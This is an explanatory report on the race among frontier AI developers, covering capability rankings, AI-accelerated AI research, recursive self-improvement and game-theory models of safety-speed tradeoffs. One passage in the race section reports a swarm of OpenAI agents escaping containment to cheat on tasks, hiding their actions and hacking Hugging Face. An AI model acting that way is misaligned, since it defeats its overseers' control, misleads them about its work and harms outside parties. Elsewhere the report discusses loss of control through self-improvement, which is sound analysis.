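# Competition among frontier AI developers and the race toward dangerous capabilities

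## The competing companies and what they are racing toward

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Few companies can afford the computing power this takes, and most of those that can are American. They sell to the same customers, recruit the same researchers and release rival models within weeks of one another. Unusually for an industry, they also use their own products to help build the next ones, and they do so more every year.

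Five American companies matter most. Anthropic makes the Claude models and listed on the stock market in November 2026. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, makes Grok, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top companies and left Meta out. The developers that trail the American companies are mostly Chinese and include the makers of the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models. They tend to publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and run them.

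### Dangerous capabilities

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could enable severe harm. Most of the concern falls on cyberattack, biological weapons and automated AI research.

Project Glasswing is an Anthropic effort to find flaws in important software before attackers do. In the project's first weeks, the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Defenders now struggle to patch flaws as fast as the model finds them. An attacker with such a model could use the same skill to find many ways to break into systems.

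The evidence in biology concerns attempted use. Martin describes an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to use Claude for research that could help build bioweapons. These attempts show that some people want such help, but they are weaker evidence of how much a model could provide.

A model that speeds up AI research does harm indirectly, by bringing other dangerous capabilities forward and leaving less time to prepare for them. Anthropic therefore keeps an early-warning threshold for this ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei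 seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has since said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

### Recursive self-improvement, stage by stage

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems designing and training their own successors. Writers differ on how much human help the definition allows. Fortune (2026) allows a little human intervention. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) defines RSI as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor autonomously, and this stricter version is what people usually mean by "full" RSI. The difference matters when companies describe their own progress. Constantin notes that in late November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap. That statement fits the loose definition, but no developer has reported meeting the strict one.

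The path can be split into four stages: AI writes the code, runs the experiments, chooses the research directions, and builds its successor unaided.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models write most of the code at the major AI companies. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Human review of all that code has become a bottleneck.

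Models also routinely run experiments, provided that a person has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone.

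A second Anthropic experiment went further and let the agents design the research as well as carry it out. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and were scored on how much of the gap they closed between a known floor and ceiling. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

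OpenAI reports similar but more uneven progress. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). More detailed figures, which OpenAI published two months later, show that its agents were still unreliable even on work of a few hours. They finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (the running of trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

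Humans still mostly choose research directions. People at OpenAI set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic tried to measure how far its models lag behind humans in this kind of judgment. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat the human 64% of the time in April 2026. But these moments were chosen because the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 others, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with that record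 can give a useful second opinion but is not yet ready to direct research.

People disagree about how much this missing judgment holds AI research back. Anthropic argues that it may matter less than researchers like to think, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, even a model that never acquired good taste in problems would speed the field up a great deal. But the same essay also brings up Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that have not sped up set the overall pace. If choosing problems well is the slow part, automating the rest gains less than it seems.

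No system has built its successor unaided. Anthropic writes that it has not reached this point and that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is not inevitable. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would still work under human supervision. Others expect full RSI sooner, and Hashim and colleagues report guesses as early as the summer of 2027. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

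Many safety experts fear that in the last stage, alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values, would not keep up with a sudden acceleration in everything else, according to Fortune. Today's models misbehave only rarely, but Anthropic warns that if each model builds the next, inherited faults could grow more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

### How close the rivals are

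Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, relaunched its Intelligence Index in October 2026 with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The questions or answers are private for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. Three weeks after the relaunch, following new releases from all three leading developers, Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

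| Model | Developer | 27 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | – | about 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | – | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | – | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 50 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 46 | – |

The two approximate scores are calculated from reported differences. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), three points lower than Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5's score changed by one point between the two dates, so a one-point gap means little. A three-point gap is not large either, since OpenAI's latest release gained more than that and Google's best score rose by ten points in three weeks.

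The ranking of models depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index but comes first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. However, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found Astra bad at software engineering. Rankings that vary in this way are roughly what one would expect of companies that are nearly level.

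xAI and Meta are harder to place. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) put the company's August model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5, but on an older version of the index, whose scores do not compare with those of November. Meta's November release, Muse Ember, competes on price: it scored 36, the same as Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost per task.

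Index points do not convert neatly into time, which is what a company loses when it waits. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where the US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei has some interest in making the sacrifice look large, but the rankings support his view that the companies are close, at least for the top three. By Anthropic's account, the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, so a lead of a few months could mean a model that handles tasks twice as long.

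### Internal models and public ones

Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can use, and a developer's staff usually have something newer. Anthropic's timeline gives separate dates for internal access to Mythos Preview and for its release. At OpenAI, spending on AI per researcher was around $150 a day into July 2026, then rose to about $600 by late August. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that it rose because employees had gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, staff had the model for up to six weeks before customers did, since it was already out when he wrote on 6 September.

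Caution about releasing models can widen this gap. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The company can still use such models itself. It has promised only to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. Such a model could therefore help build its successor months before the public can use it.

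Outsiders given access to a company's data can disclose only part of what they find. METR spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models and concluded that the company was improving them at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its stated reason was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Rivalry is therefore one reason for the secrecy, which forces competitors to guess how far behind they are. It also means that governments relying on public models to judge the danger are assessing older ones.

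### What makes it a race

Many industries have close competitors without anyone fearing the outcome. The contest in AI differs because of three conditions that hold together.

Companies have financial and technical reasons to be first. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it listed, according to Hashim and colleagues, and a better model also helps to build the next one. Anthropic observes that if some developers paused, any that continued could take the lead.

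The competing companies are close together, and the smaller a company's lead, the more of it a delay for caution uses up. Spending six weeks on security would use up half of a three-month lead, while a company two years ahead would barely notice the delay.

A failure at one company can harm everyone else. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, hid what they were doing, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI contained its agents. A developer that slows down bears all the losses from doing so, while the rest of the world shares the added safety. Martin likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

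In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut safety because the others do, but he thinks it can also spread responsible practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a race to the top, but admits that although the leading company influences the others most, being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

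His mechanism depends on reputation, so it works only if recruits, customers and journalists can tell which company is the careful one. But governments, critics and the companies' own staff apply words like "reckless", "responsible" and "innovative" on very different grounds. The questions to answer are therefore how competition and these labels each affect a developer's caution.

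## How AI that does AI research changes the value of a lead

In most industries, a three-month lead over rivals gives a company three months of extra sales, but in AI it also gives the company three months' use of a better research tool. A better model writes code faster, runs more experiments and wastes fewer of them. Its developer finds improvements sooner, trains the next model sooner, and then has an even better tool for building the one after that. The speed-up factor measures the strength of this loop. It is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it.

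A better model speeds up some parts of AI research more than others. Even if it produces ideas for improving models faster, each idea is a guess until someone tests it, and tests take chips and time.

### A worked example

Suppose Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B, and each improves its models by one unit of capability a month. Lab A then reaches level 10, where a model can double the research speed of the lab that has it. Lab B is still at level 7.

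| Months since A reached level 10 | Lab A | Lab B | Gap in capability | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 units | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 4 units | 3 months |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 5 units | 3 months |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 6 units | 3 months |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 6 units | 3 months |

B needs three months to reach level 10. In that time A gains six units and B gains three, so the capability gap grows from three units to six. After that, both labs advance two units a month, so the gap stays at six.

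B follows the same path as A three months later, so the gap in time stays constant. For example, A reaches level 12 in month 1 and B reaches it in month 4. This holds whenever a lab's speed depends only on the level of its own models. If A's level at time *t* is *x*(*t*), then B's is *x*(*t* − 3), and the capability gap is the progress A has made in the last three months. At a steady speed of *v* units a month, that is 3*v*. If AI help made both labs eight times as fast as they were at the start, the same three-month lead would be a capability gap of 24 units.

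A delay therefore sacrifices more capability as research speeds up, even though it uses up the same amount of the lead. If A waits two weeks, it gives up half a unit of progress at the old speed and a full unit at the new one. Both labs can also misjudge where they stand if they go by scores. In month 3, B is six units behind and its score has been rising by one unit a month, so it might think it is six months behind when it is still only three.

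Real labs differ in more than their starting dates, and some of those differences change the gap in time. Secrecy, for example, protects the leader's advantage. If A sold its level-10 model to everyone as soon as it was finished, and B's researchers could use it as freely as A's, B's speed would double at once. The gap would stay at three units, but at two units a month that is only a month and a half. Keeping the best model in-house preserves the full three months, so a company has a competitive reason as well as a safety reason to delay a release. When Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for themselves. Outsiders see little of this work. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presents an October account of how the companies pursue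 self-improving AI as a rare look inside.

Money can also lengthen the lead. If A reinvests its revenue in chips and advances 2.5 units a month while B advances two, A's lead grows by half a unit every month, or about a week of B's work.

Copying shortens the lead. Published methods, researchers who change employers and close study of a released model can all speed B up before its own models would have. If B's speed doubles a month early, at level 9, the gap stops growing at five units and the lead falls to two and a half months. A chip shortage also shortens the lead if it affects the leader more. If A lacks the chips to test all its ideas and advances only 1.5 units a month, B can gain half a unit a month on it once B reaches level 10.

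The example assumes a doubling. How large the real speed-up is, and whether every company gets it, are separate questions.

### From eight times the code to faster research

The most quoted figure is the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's engineers merge each day, but there are several reasons not to treat it as eightfold progress.

Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, by Anthropic's account, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the company would hardly have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes did not save it that much time. Working code can also fall short of what a project needs. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' changes that pass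 the automatic tests on a standard coding benchmark. Anthropic counts only code that it merged, which should exclude the worst of such code.

Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output would grow if they produced eight times as much code. He used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power reflecting its importance and then multiplies the results. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the power for code is one half, and eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which pushes the estimate up, and that AI helps only with code, which pushes it down.

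Anthropic also surveyed 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if the gain were literally fourfold, the company would be equally happy to have no AI tools but have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

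There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. When METR (2026) designed a survey that asked separately about the speed and value of work, it cited an earlier study in which people overestimated AI's effect on their own speed by 40 percentage points. In its review of a previous Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

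### METR's estimate at Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment measured Anthropic's models rather than the people building them. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time workers, interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

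Other reasonable methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the latest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. It adds that internal models make it hard to maintain that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, which someone could argue from public models alone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

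Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. While the assessment was under way, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

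METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, is not the explanation. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". The public cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The public also cannot tell how much of the extra speed benefits safety research, because partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

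Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Experiments also use chips, and a company whose researchers had become faster would have a strong incentive to buy them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the chips used for research. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46%. By this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli infers what Anthropic probably did from its incentives, which is enough to cast doubt on the 80% figure but not to establish the right one.

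### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI really has doubled progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

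Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments are fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to be four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Taking this into account, Cotra estimates that labour has to be about ten times as productive, with wide uncertainty. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally, though such reports have the weaknesses already described.

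The same calculation also works forwards, starting from the code. Kwa's figure of 2.8 times the output per researcher would make algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast, the square root of 2.8. If algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of all progress, overall progress would be only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Eight times the code could therefore mean a fairly modest speed-up, even before allowing for the code's quality or for ideas getting harder to find. METR's figure is higher partly because it covers later months, when models were better, and partly because AI now helps with more than code.

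### Google DeepMind's two accounts

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

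DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's new head, gave a different explanation at the end of November, crediting recursive self-improvement (RSI) for Gemini's recovery. Both accounts can be true. Google released more Gemini 4 models between the two accounts, and AI may have contributed more to those than to Argon. AI can also contribute a lot to a good model without speeding up the lab's progress beyond its old trend, if it only offsets the growing difficulty of the work. Still, the October account rests on an index and a count of code changes, while Kavukcuoglu's claim, made in an interview, is closer to an opinion. Each account also suited its occasion, because finding no speed-up is reassuring about safety and crediting self-improvement flatters a lab that has just made a comeback.

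### TasteVal: choosing experiments well

If chips for experiments are scarce, a model that chooses experiments well is worth more than one that merely codes quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another AI model, the same one in every run, writes and runs all the code. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks include choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task is the standard for comparison.

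A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40 has an efficiency multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results showed no such acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months throughout, so recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good solutions. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The human submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not require much invention. In a smaller trial on four of the tasks, hiding the scoring method from the models roughly halved their multipliers, though the drop was not statistically significant.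 Unlike these tasks, frontier research seldom has a clear score, and it uses far more than one chip.

Models seem to do worse when nobody can check the answer quickly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Humans agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore be very good at running a research project but poor at judging which project to start.

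### Why the measurements differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different stages of the same process. Code is an input to a researcher's work, which is an input to better algorithms, which are one of two main inputs to a better model. The gain shrinks at each stage, so one company can have eightfold, threefold and 1.4-fold speed-ups at different stages in the same month.

Epoch AI found that the public measures showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have deliberately trained their models to improve. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks. Progress may be slower on less clearly specified work, which includes much research.

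A comparison with the past also depends on the period chosen as the baseline. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration. Other things besides AI will also have changed since then. When Mythos Preview appeared, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain such a strong model.

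Companies may also differ in how much they get out of AI. Anthropic could be getting more than Google DeepMind did up to October, in which case the race has changed more than an industry average would show. In the worked example, both labs get the same doubling at the same level. If one company makes better use of equally good models, its lead grows in time as well as in capability.

The evidence as a whole supports a speed-up at Anthropic that could be slight or as much as threefold. The best single estimate is twofold, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that figure for every frontier developer.

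### Does the winner take everything?

A developer that pauses risks losing its lead, as Anthropic warns, but it could hope to win it back. A stronger argument holds that RSI would turn a small lead into a permanent one. It needs four premises:

1. The company with the best model does AI research fastest.
2. Each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one.
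3. Rivals cannot obtain the leader's improvements by copying or buying them.
4. The leader can turn its extra capability into a permanent advantage before rivals reach the same level.

The best supported of these claims is that better models speed up research. However, Google DeepMind's October report shows that a company can have a frontier model and see no clear gain from it. Chips and good management also affect how fast a company moves.

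Whether the gains compound depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Greenblatt's formula, if the chips for research stay fixed and every doubling in the quality of AI software also doubles the research labour that AI supplies, each doubling makes research about 46% more productive. Progress then keeps accelerating as long as each doubling is less than 46% harder to achieve than the last, and slows if the difficulty rises faster than that. Nobody has measured this difficulty well at the frontier. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of the compounding leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over that period, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Among the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies.

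Compute is the main reason for scepticism. If labour can substitute for experiments less than Greenblatt's formula assumes, extra AI researchers will be left waiting for chips. The company with the most chips would then lead, whatever its model could do. Tadepalli therefore concludes that limits on research compute would slow the acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn's results weaken the objection but do not remove it. A model that gets the same result from half the computing time eases the constraint, but even after every wasteful experiment is cut, the remaining ones still need compute.

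Imitation has been fast so far. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) showed that by the end of September Google's new model had tied with OpenAI's best on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, 23 points above Google's last comparable model. Google had not released a model of that class for more than seven months. This shows that a company can fall behind in public and catch up with a single release. But Google is one of the richest companies in the world, and it caught up while AI was still speeding up research by a factor of around two at most. Catching up would be much harder for a poorer rival, or for one facing a leader with a secret tenfold speed-up.

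The weakest premise is that a temporary advantage becomes permanent. Suppose Lab A's first doubling of capability takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Mathematically, all the remaining doublings fit into the next three months. In practice, A would run into some limit of chips, energy or physics, and Lab B, following the same path three months behind, would reach the same limit. To keep its lead permanently, A would have to use those three months to stop B from catching up, for instance by buying up the chips, taking B's customers or disabling its systems.

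Anthropic gives a reason to doubt that this would be easy. It argues in its own essay that even full RSI would not immediately change how factories, markets and societies work, because much of the world changes at its own pace. A company with a vastly better model would still need time to build data centres and sign contracts, and its government might object to what it did with the lead. Software is the exception, because a cyberattack needs no factory, and a three-month lead in software could be enough to do lasting damage to a rival.

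A lead of a few months may therefore end without any company winning permanently. But a lead of that length gives the largest advantage in capability when research is moving fastest, which is also when a company has the least time to check each new model before using it to build the next.

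## Why rivals trade safety for speed: the basic models

A company that causes a disaster usually suffers from it too, so it is not obvious why rivals should make it less careful. Researchers have tried to explain this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A race can have a very dangerous equilibrium even if every player fears disaster.

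### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

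A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be just under *s* − Δ. If it accepts second place instead, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It therefore stays behind as long as

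(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader sets its safety at no more than its lead divided by the enmity. If it is any more careful, the second team gains by being reckless enough to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5 the risk falls to 40%, and with an enmity of 0.3 or below it is zero. The second team never wins in this equilibrium, but the leader still reduces its safety to avoid being overtaken.

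The lead in this model is a fraction of the work needed for complete safety. A lead of 0.3 means that the leader could do 30% of that work before a rival that did none caught up. If complete safety took ten months, this lead would be three months. If complete safety took only three months, a three-month lead would be enough to achieve it at any level of enmity. Reducing the time needed for safety work therefore lowers the risk as surely as lengthening the lead does, and it may be easier, since the leading AI companies are nearly level.

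### More teams, and teams that know more

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely. When µ is high, capability determines who wins the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

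In the simplest case, the teams have no information, so all *n* choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

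The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every case in the table. But it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

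More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands must choose one level of safety for every situation, including those in which it would have won easily, whereas a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, although knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and µ are both low. "Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now follow each other's scores on public rankings, and only the unreleased models remain hidden.

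### A prize with negative value

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, winning is never worse than having no race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) dropped that assumption in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

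If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number of firms, they continue to race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for the firm that gets there first.

Racing to build AGI can be rational even when every firm would be better off if nobody built it. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, and that otherwise the winner gains 10 and the losers gain nothing. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and a loser's is −8. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, because it could get 0 by stopping. But if someone is going to build it anyway, a firm is better off winning than losing. As Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026),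 firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they are in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

In this example, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Winning is worth 6 more than losing whether the catastrophe subtracts 20 or 2,000, because the winner and the losers both bear the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains the same result for firms deciding when to deploy an AI system. A loss that appears in every player's payoff cancels out, so it deters nobody. This would explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn of extinction and keep building AI.

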